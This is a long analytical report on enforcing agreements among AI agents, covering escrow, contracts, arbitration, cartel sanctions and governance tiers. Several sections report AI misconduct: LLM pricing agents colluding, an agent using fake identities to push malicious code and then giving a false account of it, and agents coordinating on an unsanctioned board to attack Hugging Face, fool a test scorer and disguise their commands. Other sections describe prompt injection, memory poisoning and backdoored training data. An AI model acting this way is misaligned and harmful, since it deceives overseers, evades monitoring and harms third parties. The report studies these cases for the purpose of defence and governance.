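Suppose the furniture maker and the bracket supplier each decide whether to keep their agreement, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that party gets 5 and the other gets 0. Breaking the agreement therefore gives a party a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Two agents that reason this way will both break the agreement and get 1 each, although they could have had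 3 each by keeping it.

Now suppose that whoever breaks the agreement loses F:

| One party's payoff | The other keeps the agreement | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Breaks it | 5 − F | 1 − F |

Keeping the agreement is better in the first column if the penalty F is more than 2, and in the second if F is more than 1. With a penalty above 2, both parties therefore do best by keeping the agreement whatever the other does, so each earns 3 and neither pays the penalty. A penalty between 1 and 2 is too small, because each party does better by doing the opposite of what it expects from the other, so a party that trusts the other to keep the agreement will still cheat.

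A penalty has to be larger if it might not be collected. If the victim collects it only 40% of the time, it has to exceed 2 / 0.4 = 5. A promise to pay a penalty is also no more reliable than the original promise, so someone else needs the power to collect it.

### Escrow, code, courts and mediators

If the deposit goes into escrow, a fraudster with no brackets to sell gets nothing. But an honest supplier may want the deposit to buy steel, and it cannot spend money held in escrow. The parties could compromise by releasing 1,000 of the 3,000 euros once a steel mill confirms the supplier's order, which would limit the furniture maker's loss to 1,000 euros. The purchasing agent should choose an escrow service that its company has already approved, since a fraudster may suggest one that he runs.

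A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. The parties don't have to trust an escrow company, and neither can stop a payment that the program requires. This works well if the condition is also digital, such as the arrival of another payment. If the condition is the delivery of a pallet of brackets, the program needs a signed message from someone who can confirm it, such as the courier, and the courier may not know what is in the boxes. The program also carries out any mistakes in its terms, so if someone typed 400 brackets instead of 4,000, it would release the money after a tenth of the order arrived.

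A legal contract handles mistakes and surprises better because a judge can interpret it. If the sales agent signs within its delegated authority, the furniture maker can argue that the supplier is bound, although the law on this is unsettled. But enforcing a contract is expensive. Suppose a lawsuit costs 1,500 euros and has a 60% chance of recovering the money. The furniture maker would gain 300 euros on average by suing over 3,000 euros, but lose 300 on average by suing over 2,000. A supplier that knows this can safely ignore the contract on small orders.

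Game theorists also study a kind of mediator that publishes its rule in advance and acts for anyone who delegates the decision to it. In the game above, the mediator could keep the agreement for both parties if both delegate, and break it for a party that delegates alone. If the other party delegates, an agent earns 3 by delegating too and only 1 by acting alone and breaking the agreement. If the other party breaks the agreement without delegating, the agent earns 1 by delegating, which is the most it can get. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and the rule requires no penalty.

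But the mediator must control the actions it promises to take. It could hold a payment and a digital design file and exchange them at the same time, but it can't run the supplier's factory.

### The deposit from agreement to refund

For the bracket order, the parties could combine a legal contract with escrow. Suppose their agents sign a contract for 4,000 brackets at 6,000 euros, with delivery within 30 days, and name an escrow service and an arbitrator. The order could then proceed as follows:

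1. The purchasing agent pays the 3,000-euro deposit into escrow. The escrow service confirms this to the sales agent, and the supplier starts production.
2. When the brackets are ready, the purchasing agent pays the other 3,000 euros into escrow. The supplier ships only after this, so the buyer can't take the brackets and keep the balance.
3. If nothing arrives by day 30, the escrow service refunds the furniture maker.
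4. If the brackets arrive, the furniture maker has five days to inspect them. If it accepts them or doesn't respond, the escrow service pays the supplier.
5. If the furniture maker complains in time, the money stays in escrow until the arbitrator decides.

Without the deadline in step 4, a buyer could block payment to the supplier indefinitely by not answering. The brackets cost 1.50 euros each, so if the arbitrator finds that 600 are rusty, the furniture maker gets back 900 euros and the supplier receives 5,100.

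Escrow prevents the simplest frauds, but the supplier can still ship bad brackets and the buyer can still complain about good ones. Whether either profits from this depends on how well the arbitrator can find out what happened.

### Which mechanism worked best for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these mechanisms using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every combination of partners.

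The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In a public goods game, three players chose whether to contribute to a common pot. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but the player who named it also took $2 from the other, so each had an incentive to undercut the other slightly.

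With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing each other again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, agents changed partners every round but could see what their new partner had recently done. One version also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. A contract specified payments between agents based on their actions.

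The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results for a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not measured |
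| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked best in the mixed population. Mediators did almost as well once the weaker models had become rare, since much of the mediators' disadvantage came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failing to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation in theory, so the large differences in results must come from how the models used them. Universal defection also remains a stable outcome under the proof.

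A contract that helps the group may still be bad for one member. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% under contracts, which was possible because other players paid it. Claude earned 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". An operator should check what its own agent has agreed to give away.

Reputation had only a weak effect in this study, whereas written gossip greatly increased cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' donation games. The form of the record may explain part of the difference. In the study with the weak result, the models saw lists of past actions, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

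The results of these games are good evidence that language models can design and use enforceable agreements. But enforcement was automatic, free and never mistaken, and everyone could see what each player had done, so the results are much weaker evidence that agents could settle a dispute over facts, such as an argument about rusty brackets.

### AI systems that negotiate, arbitrate and monitor

Forethought sketches how AI could make each stage of such a deal easier. For negotiation, each side would have an AI delegate that reads its principal's documents, asks about unclear preferences and chooses a strategy. The delegates would communicate through a neutral system run by a trusted third party. This system would receive private information from both sides, keep it confidential and look for a deal both would like. The delegates would then bring the proposal to their principals and explain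 the trade-offs.

Both sides may have a reason to lie to the neutral system. Suppose the supplier would accept 5,600 euros for the brackets and the furniture maker would pay up to 6,400. A system that splits the difference proposes 6,000. If the purchasing agent claims that its limit is 5,800, the proposal falls to 5,700 and the furniture maker saves 300 euros. But if the sales agent also exaggerates and demands at least 5,900, the system finds no deal, even though any price between 5,600 and 6,400 would have suited both. Forethought accepts that no design can remove this incentive entirely without giving up many good deals. It aims for systems in which lying rarely helps, or in which agents can't easily tell when it would.

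People can already try such delegates on small matters, like the office temperature. High-stakes negotiation needs better security than anyone can provide today. Developers also don't know how to make sure a delegate serves its principal's real interests instead of proposing whatever will please the principal at the time.

Before any dispute, Forethought's arbitration system would extract the main terms from the contract, ask both parties to confirm its interpretation, and suggest changes where the contract was unclear, for example because it didn't mention rust. If the furniture maker later complained, the system would collect the order, messages and delivery records, interview both sides and accept further evidence. It would consider the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent and those of the two parties, and simulate a debate between these viewpoints if they conflicted.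 It would then explain its decision and instruct the escrow service to pay.

A party that submitted evidence that was very likely fraudulent would face a small extra penalty. Either party could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one for a human review, and could ultimately go to court. If the first decision cost 20 euros instead of 1,500, the furniture maker could afford to pursue its 900-euro claim, and the supplier would have less reason to ship rusty brackets.

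According to Forethought, current models can perform basic versions of every step up to the decision, but their judgement may not be good enough when the stakes are high. Evidence about the physical world is especially hard to check. A photograph of rusty brackets may be AI-generated, or the brackets may have got wet in the furniture maker's own yard. An independent inspector could examine a sample on delivery, but this would add to the cost. Forethought therefore suggests starting with disputes that are entirely digital.

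Nobody can yet verify that an AI arbitrator is neutral. Attestation could show which program made the decision, but not that the program is fair. Testers could swap the parties' names in old cases and see whether the decisions change. This would expose a crude preference for large companies, but it could miss a bias that only appears when one party uses a particular phrase. Forethought also proposes running an AI arbitrator alongside human ones for a while, with only the human decisions counting. Even a fair AI arbitrator would need courts to recognise its decisions, or a contract that transfers the money automatically.

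In confidential monitoring, an AI intermediary would check sensitive information without revealing it to the other side. Suppose the furniture maker has designed its own bracket and the supplier promises not to make it for anyone else. A monitor could search the supplier's production records and report only whether the supplier had kept its promise, so the furniture maker would learn nothing about other customers. But the supplier could keep a second set of records, and an attacker who broke into the monitor could steal the secrets of every company that used it. Forethought puts confidential monitoring last among its six main sketches, which it orders roughly by how achievable they are with present technology.

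### Undoing a completed action

An arbitrator decides who should bear a loss, whereas a rollback tries to remove the loss by undoing the action that caused it.

Suppose a faulty purchasing agent orders the 4,000 brackets twice. If the furniture maker notices within an hour, the supplier can cancel the second order and the escrow service can return the deposit, at almost no cost to anyone. If it notices after ten days, the supplier may have spent 2,000 euros on steel and cut it to size. Returning the whole deposit would leave the supplier with the loss, although it did nothing wrong. A fairer rule would let the furniture maker cancel and get back its deposit minus the supplier's costs.

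Some actions cannot be undone. If an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, deleting the email won't make the competitor forget the prices. A payment by smart contract may also be final unless the contract includes a way to reverse it.

Buyers could use rollbacks to cheat. If the price of brackets falls after a buyer orders them, the buyer could falsely claim that an attacker had hijacked its agent and cancel the order. The right to cancel should expire, and the buyer should have to support its claim with logs that its agent couldn't alter. A short delay before an order becomes final would avoid many of these disputes. It could last an hour for a small order and a day for a large one.

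### The same penalty can hold a cartel together

Two bracket suppliers that agree to keep their prices high would face the same payoffs. Each earns 3 if both keep the agreement, but one that secretly undercuts the other earns 5. Without enforcement, each has a reason to cheat, which is good for the furniture maker. A penalty above 2 solves the suppliers' problem just as it solved the buyer's and seller's.

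Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so human cartels have to rely on trust or threats. A smart contract could enforce the agreement instead. Each supplier might deposit 10,000 euros in a program that pays the money to the others if that supplier's public price falls below 1.80 euros a bracket. A confidential monitor could check for secret discounts without revealing any member's customers to the others, and would also hide the scheme from investigators. Even a neutral mediator could help the two suppliers agree on a price.

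The simplest remedy is to instruct agents not to collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared this with published rules backed by automatic sanctions. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. There were two firms, and each could make the same two products. Colluding firms tended to divide the market, each concentrating on a different product.

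The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. One group of firms had no rules, and another had a written ban on collusion in its instructions. For the third group, the researchers published a file that set out the rules, the sanctions and how to regain good standing.

A program with fixed thresholds checked this third group's public market data for signs of collusion, such as unusually specialised production. A firm that crossed a threshold received a warning at first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines. The program recorded every step in a log that it could add to but not alter.

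Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the sanctions to deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers sanctions and S is the expected loss from them. This is the same condition as for an uncertain penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. Each column of the table covers 90 runs:

| | No rules | Written ban | Published rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
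| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average severity of collusion for all six pairs of models. The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

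The drop from 50% to 5.6% probably overstates the benefit to customers. The program that imposed the sanctions looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two features to measure collusion. Firms could therefore have learned to make both products while still keeping output low and prices high. Total profit fell by only 16%, and fines may account for part of that. Clearer guidance may also have contributed to the improvement, because the third group received a notice every round about its status and how to recover. The program corrected collusion more often than it prevented it. It issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, whereas in the simple game nobody pays the penalty.

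Sanctions also worked better than warnings in a pricing experiment. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices and measured them on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Sellers told to avoid actions that undermine profitability reached 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge and the chance of detection reduced it to 0.08, even though the sellers didn't know the formula and saw only their lower profits.

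Garra based this penalty on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel settles on, but a fixed fine does not. A third seller that set random prices near the competitive level had an even larger effect, pushing the other two sellers' prices below that level. Each condition had only seven runs, and the penalty relied on knowing the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

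The wording of ordinary instructions also mattered. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the sellers scored −0.17 without any regulator. An operator could therefore cause or avoid collusion unintentionally. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so such instructions are worth including, but a marketplace shouldn't rely on them. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that penalties introduced after agents had begun to collude did not reliably stop them, so a marketplace should also have its sanctions in place from the start.

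### Making enforcement less useful to cartels

Enforcement could favour honest firms if it depended on someone who can refuse unlawful contracts. Regulators could require an escrow service to ask what each deposit is for, reject price-fixing agreements, and return the money if a court declares a contract void. Honest firms would lose little, since a court would uphold their contracts anyway. The main exception would be honest firms in countries with slow or corrupt courts, where automatic enforcement is most valuable. A cartel could still write its own smart contract, but it would have to do without the marketplace's escrow, arbitrators and monitors.

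Refusing to enforce cartel agreements probably helps most against one-off schemes, such as bidders colluding on a single large order. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, agents that met only once rarely cooperated without a mechanism, but repetition alone secured more than half of the benefits of cooperation. Suppliers that compete every week can punish a price cut with one of their own, so they may not need a contract to sustain a cartel.

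A marketplace can do more against these regular competitors by bringing in new sellers and keeping rivals' data separate. Keppo and colleagues link their finding on access to rivals' prices to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The case targeted information sharing between competitors. An AI mediator that learns every supplier's lowest acceptable price would raise the same concern, even if it never passed one supplier's figure to another.

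Confidentiality can also have limits. The furniture maker and the supplier have good reasons to hide their contract from competitors, but few honest reasons to hide it from a competition authority with a court order. The marketplace could store an encrypted copy that the authority can open only with a court order. It could also automatically report a few suspicious terms, such as a penalty for charging other customers less. An ordinary purchase of brackets rarely needs such a term, so the authority could look for cartels without reading everyone's contracts.

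Secret side agreements are harder to find because the parties keep them out of the marketplace. A buyer could require each bidder to declare that it has no agreement with the others and to back the declaration with a deposit. Suppose three suppliers have each deposited 5,000 euros and could each gain 2,000 by rigging the bids. The first to prove the scheme keeps its own deposit and receives half of the other two deposits. It therefore gains 5,000 euros by reporting, compared with 2,000 by staying silent. This puts the suppliers back in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to betray the others.

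The cartel could respond by penalizing informers, so the reward would have to exceed whatever penalty the cartel can collect. Cartels also have a reason to avoid signing a side agreement, since it would make the scheme easy to prove. A reward for informers would do little against suppliers whose agents collude only by watching each other's prices, because those suppliers sign nothing.

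## How bad actors get around the infrastructure

A cartel can use a marketplace's escrow and contracts while following every procedure. Other bad actors avoid the procedures, pass them with someone else's credentials, or tamper with the tools and records that everyone relies on. Bad actors have already used some of these methods in practice, researchers have demonstrated others only in experiments, and a few are supported only by argument. Reid and colleagues draw this distinction in their account of open environments.

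### Staying outside the system

Nobody can force every agent to carry a credential. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but Reid and colleagues point out that people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Companies also have little reason to vouch for agents they don't control. A significant share of today's agents therefore have no identity that others can verify.

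Counterparties can respond by refusing to deal with agents that lack credentials, and this works better as credentials spread. Suppose there are 950 responsible agents and 50 bad ones, and none of the bad ones has a credential. If half of the responsible agents also lack one, an agent without a credential has about a 10% chance of being bad. If only 5% lack one, the chance is about 51%. Buyers then have a stronger reason to refuse agents without credentials, which gives responsible operators a stronger reason to get credentials. Fraudsters without credentials have fewer potential victims, but the 48 or so responsible agents that still lack credentials also lose their customers.

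Refusing unidentified agents protects against fraud less well when enquiries are cheap to send. Suppose a fraudster wins a 3,000-euro deposit from one in every 100 enquiries sent to recipients that accept unidentified agents, so that each of these enquiries is worth 30 euros on average. If an enquiry costs 5 euros of someone's time, the fraud stops paying once 83% of recipients refuse. If an agent can send it for 5 cents, 99.8% have to refuse. The few recipients that still accept unidentified agents, probably small companies without the software to check credentials, would then receive all of the fraudulent enquiries.

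An agent can pose as a person. Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines. Refusing to deal with bad actors doesn't prevent harm that needs no one's consent, such as breaking into a system or posting a prompt injection where other agents will read it. Agents excluded from the infrastructure can also still trade with each other.

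The extreme case is an agent that copies itself, obtains its own computing power and keeps running after its operator believes it has shut down. So far this concern is mainly theoretical. Operators can limit how many copies of their agents run and how much they spend in total, but nobody has the authority to shut down the copies once they have spread across the open internet.

### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

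A bad actor can steal a credential, rent one from its owner, or set up a front company and apply for one. Theft is the easiest to demonstrate, since agents in Okta's tests gave away passwords and tokens. The argument that bad actors could rent credentials or use front companies relies mainly on analogy with human fraud, though owners of ERC-8004 identities can already transfer them along with their ratings.

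Short expiry times limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they don't stop someone who rents one from its owner, because the owner keeps renewing it. Asking the agent to sign a fresh random number doesn't help either, because the owner's software can sign it on the renter's behalf. The marketplace could hold owners liable for everything anyone does with their credentials. This would deter an established company from renting out its credentials, but not an owner with nothing to lose.

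Limits on new members can make front companies unprofitable. Suppose it costs 2,000 euros to set up a company that passes the business register's checks, and each fraud brings in 3,000 euros. If each fraud has a 30% chance of getting the company expelled, it commits 3.3 frauds on average and takes 10,000 euros. Even if the first fraud always led to expulsion, the fraudster would make a profit of 1,000 euros. But if the marketplace caps the deposits new members can collect at 500 euros, the company takes only about 1,670 euros on average, which is less than it cost to set up. A patient fraudster could still trade honestly until the marketplace raises the cap, then commit larger frauds.

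### Fake reviewers and a real maintainer

Ordinary online accounts are even easier to obtain, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

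In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When a user of GitHub, the site that hosts the project, publicly identified the code as malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed to have included the malicious part by accident. According to The Record, it also timed further fake endorsements to look like independent feedback. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempt.

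The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the tests found and used them. Banning the agent that opened an account would therefore not have stopped later agents from using it.

AISI advises caution in interpreting these findings. It observed few events, under unusual conditions, and it doesn't know how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it.

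A shared identity system could have exposed the fake reviewers. If each account had required proof of personhood, the agent would have needed a different person's credential for every endorsement. If each account had been linked to a responsible operator, the maintainer could have seen that the same operator was behind all the praise. Neither rule would have shown that the code was malicious, since the agent could have submitted it without using fake accounts. Identity rules would also burden the many open-source contributors who have good reasons to use pseudonyms.

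Tighter access rules would probably have helped more. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, but did not limit which sites they could act on or tell them not to deceive people. Its security team noticed the problem only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. The last safeguard was people who read the code carefully, and AISI acknowledges that they sometimes only narrowly succeeded.

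### Hijacking an agent that everyone trusts

An attacker who hijacks the bracket supplier's sales agent needs no fake identities, because the agent keeps its valid credentials, certificate and good ratings.

Prompt injection attempts are common where agents gather. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. One participant posted the same injection 60 times. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Other researchers found that anyone could edit existing Moltbook posts, so a post could become dangerous after an agent's operator had checked it.

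In experiments, malicious instructions have also copied themselves from one agent to the next, which Lee and Tiwari (2024) call *Prompt Infection*. How far an infection spreads depends on how many agents each victim contacts and what share of them obey. If each hijacked agent writes to 20 others and 10% follow the instructions, every victim produces two more, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. If filters cut that share to 4%, every victim produces 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak dies out after about five victims in total. A filter that misses many attacks can still protect a large population, at least until attackers reword their messages to get past it.

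A stronger defence separates reading from acting. One agent, which cannot take any other action, reads the supplier's message and passes on only the price, quantity and delivery date. A second agent, which can prepare payments, never sees the original text. The software can also label every piece of information with its source, so investigators can trace a bad instruction and the policy software can apply stricter checks to anything from an unknown source.

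But the purchasing agent still has to rely on some of what strangers write. A false bank account number looks like a real one, so the policy software has to check it against another source. Having more agents review the message may not help much, because they can be persuaded too. In one set of experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate between language models reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

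*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that a hijacked agent could get around narrow permissions by asking another agent to use a tool that the first is not allowed to use. The second agent's software therefore needs to check whether the original request had the necessary authority. Hatami and colleagues also expect attackers to use deepfakes to convince the people who approve risky actions, which is another reason to confirm new bank details by calling a known number.

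Cleaning up a hijacked agent is harder if it has a long-term memory. Wibowo and Polyzos describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a record that influences the agent later. If the supplier replaces the agent's keys but restores the poisoned memory, the agent may be hijacked again. The supplier needs a copy of the memory from before the attack, so it has to find out when the attack began.

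### Spreading harm through shared tools

Corrupting a tool that thousands of agents use is faster than hijacking the agents one at a time. The attacker doesn't need any relationship with the victims, and a company that has carefully tested its own agents can still be affected.

Attacks through the tools agents use have already happened. Hatami and colleagues cite a 2025 disclosure that an updated MCP server secretly copied every email it processed to an attacker. Reid and colleagues report confirmed incidents involving agent "skills", which are packages of written instructions that teach an agent a task. In experiments, instructions hidden in skill documentation got past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

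Attackers could also compromise the language model that agents are built on. *Malice in Agentland* (2026), another study that Reid and colleagues cite, poisoned a small fraction of the examples used to train agents. The resulting models leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time when a hidden trigger appeared, and the backdoor survived later training. Any agent built on such a model would have the same backdoor.

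Tool signing doesn't cover what a tool returns. A currency converter with a valid signature could answer the same question correctly 1,000 times, then add an instruction to the next answer. The purchasing agent's software should therefore accept only a number from the converter and discard any text. This is easy for exchange rates but much harder for a tool that summarises contracts, because the agent needs the text.

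A signature also doesn't protect users if an attacker takes over the publisher, because the malicious update will carry a valid signature. Waiting a few days before installing updates gives others time to discover the problem, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

Once someone discovers a harmful tool, every registry that lists it has to remove it and every agent that uses it has to learn of the removal. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Reid and colleagues find no equivalent that works across agent registries. An operator that stopped a widely used tool could also face claims from companies whose work it interrupted, and its legal protection is unclear.

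### Building channels that nobody approved

Monitoring an official channel helps only if agents use it. Security researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a prompt injection could make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and receive an attacker's messages through it. In AISI's tests, one agent used public GitHub messages to offer to collaborate with others working on the same challenge.

The largest known case preceded the July attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from six days of agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat on them noticed traces of other agents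 in a shared software repository and began leaving messages there.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work and developed rules for vetoing or halting it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board during its active periods. The agents built some of their own coordination infrastructure within days. This was easier for them than it would be for strangers, because many of them shared the same goal.

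The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the program that scored the test to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the answers alone would have been enough. The agents responded to the monitoring they expected by trying to defeat it rather than giving up.

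Some agents learned to disguise the commands in their own transcripts. The investigators found such disguises, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These disguises are a reason to rely on logs from the systems that receive an agent's actions. The investigation was limited because its data omitted a small part of the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

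Stricter access rules could have closed the board. The agents needed only the permissions for installing software, but the repository let them see traces of each other's activity. Giving each agent a separate storage area would have removed this channel. The agents might still have collaborated, because they also used less important boards, one of which started about five hours before the main one.

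Shared identity rules would have changed less. The agents belonged to OpenAI, so they would have passed any check of who ran them. Individual identifiers could have helped OpenAI see which agents were writing to the board. Hugging Face could have traced the attack more easily if the agents had signed their requests, but an agent that is breaking in has no reason to sign anything, and requiring identification for access affects only agents that request it.

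No operator can remove every channel that agents could use to send signals. Two agents can signal each other through any shared file, calendar or price that both can change. Operators can reduce the number of these channels, limit how much an agent may write to them and look for agents that suddenly start acting together. They may still miss messages in a private code, or in a shorthand that agents have developed for efficiency and people cannot read.

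### Capturing what newcomers rely on

A new purchasing agent has no experience of its own, so it depends on registries, ratings and the habits of established agents. Whoever controls these can influence the agent without hijacking it or breaking any rule it checks.

The ERC-8004 study found that fake ratings are already common, but Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. There is some evidence of the individual steps this would involve. Agents in the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, wrote their own public conventions for contacting other agents and added themselves to registries, though for a harmless purpose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) found that groups of language models can settle on shared conventions without central direction and develop strong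 collective biases in the process.

An early advantage can also grow without fraud. Suppose two suppliers are equally good, but one has ten positive ratings and the other has none. If every purchasing agent picks the supplier with more ratings and leaves a positive one, the first supplier will have 110 ratings after 100 orders and the second will still have none. The marketplace could send one in ten small orders to suppliers without a record, with payment held in escrow because some of them will be fraudsters. This would give the second supplier a chance to show that it is just as good.

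Reid and colleagues also describe a possible loop in which more capable agents win better deals, spend the extra money on computing power and become even more capable. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that more capable agents secured better deals in negotiations with weaker ones, but researchers have not observed the complete loop.

Possible defences include limits on any one participant's influence, several competing registries, and occasional resets of scores. All have drawbacks. For example, competing registries may disagree about whether a supplier is trustworthy, and a reset erases honest records along with manipulated ones. Bad actors would also have reason to seize the power to order a reset. Habits are harder to reset than scores because they exist in thousands of separate agents. If established sales agents all expect to see competitors' prices before they quote, a newcomer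 may adopt the practice even though no one has agreed to form a cartel.

### Which mechanisms reach which bad actors

The entries in the table below are judgements, not measurements. "Stops" means that a mechanism prevents the actor's usual harm wherever someone enforces it. "Slows" means that it makes the harm smaller, rarer or more expensive to cause, and "misses" means that the actor can carry on much as before.

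No mechanism fully stops a hijacked agent or one that pursues its own aims. Limits enforced outside the agent are the most effective defense against both, because they don't depend on the agent's honesty or fear of punishment. Malicious principals are easier to stop in ordinary trade, where escrow can withhold the money they want.

| Mechanism | Malicious principal | Careless operator | Hijacked agent | Agent with its own aims |
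|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Slows, unless he uses a front company or has nothing to lose | Slows, because liability encourages care | Misses, because the credentials are genuine | Slows, if it cannot get another identity |
| Certification and attestation | Misses, because a sound agent can serve a fraud | Slows, by revealing missing safeguards | Misses, if the program stays the same | Slows, if tests reveal the behaviour |
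| Signed cards and tools | Slows, by preventing impersonation but not new names | Slows, by blocking tools that have changed | Slows, by blocking altered tools but not harmful messages | Misses |
| Spending limits and permissions | Slows, because the victim's own limits cap the loss | Stops actions beyond the limits | Slows, by capping the damage | Slows, until it finds other access |
| Monitored channels | Slows, if he uses them | Stops floods of faulty requests | Slows, by revealing unusual activity | Slows, until it builds another channel |
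| Reputation | Slows, if new names and fake ratings are expensive | Slows, by warning later customers | Misses, because the agent keeps its good record | Misses, until someone reports harm |
| Escrow and deposits | Stops simple non-delivery, but only slows disputes over quality | Slows, by leaving time to cancel | Slows, unless the payment bypasses escrow | Misses, if it breaks in instead of trading |

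## Who sets the rules and who oversees them

Most of these mechanisms help only where someone can enforce them, so the furniture maker's protection depends partly on who has authority over the place where the two agents meet.

### What someone can enforce at each tier

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two of their agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by a platform. An open environment has no common rules except those that participants choose to adopt.

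| | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues identities | The organisation | An issuer that the members accept | Anyone, but nobody has to accept the result |
| Who sets standards | The organisation | The members or the platform | Voluntary bodies |
| Who can exclude an agent | The organisation, which can shut it down | The platform, which can expel it but not shut it down | Each counterparty, which can only refuse to deal |
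| Who compensates victims | The organisation | Whoever the agreement makes responsible | Whoever the victim can find and sue |

A company's tier depends on its own choices, regardless of how capable its agents are, and it may change tiers without noticing. For example, if the furniture maker builds a chat service for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the service is dealing with an agent that the company does not control.

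Shared rules can make dealings between organisations routine. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, but both countries follow the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Shared rules also give victims somewhere to complain. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone but can use the marketplace's dispute process. On the open internet, the buyer would have no such process unless the two companies had agreed on one.

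Much of the technology for open environments exists, but nobody runs it on everyone's behalf. Reid and colleagues identify several jobs that no one has taken on:

- issuing credentials that most counterparties accept
- telling everyone who might rely on a credential that its issuer has revoked it
- keeping reputation records that work across platforms and resist fake identities
- watching for groups of agents that are gaining unusual power, since no platform sits between all the participants
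- keeping agents' messages readable to people
- stopping a failure that spreads across several registries

They suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to set up a widely trusted issuer. They also expect shared infrastructure to be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents are already operating in other ways.

### A platform, a consortium or a public register

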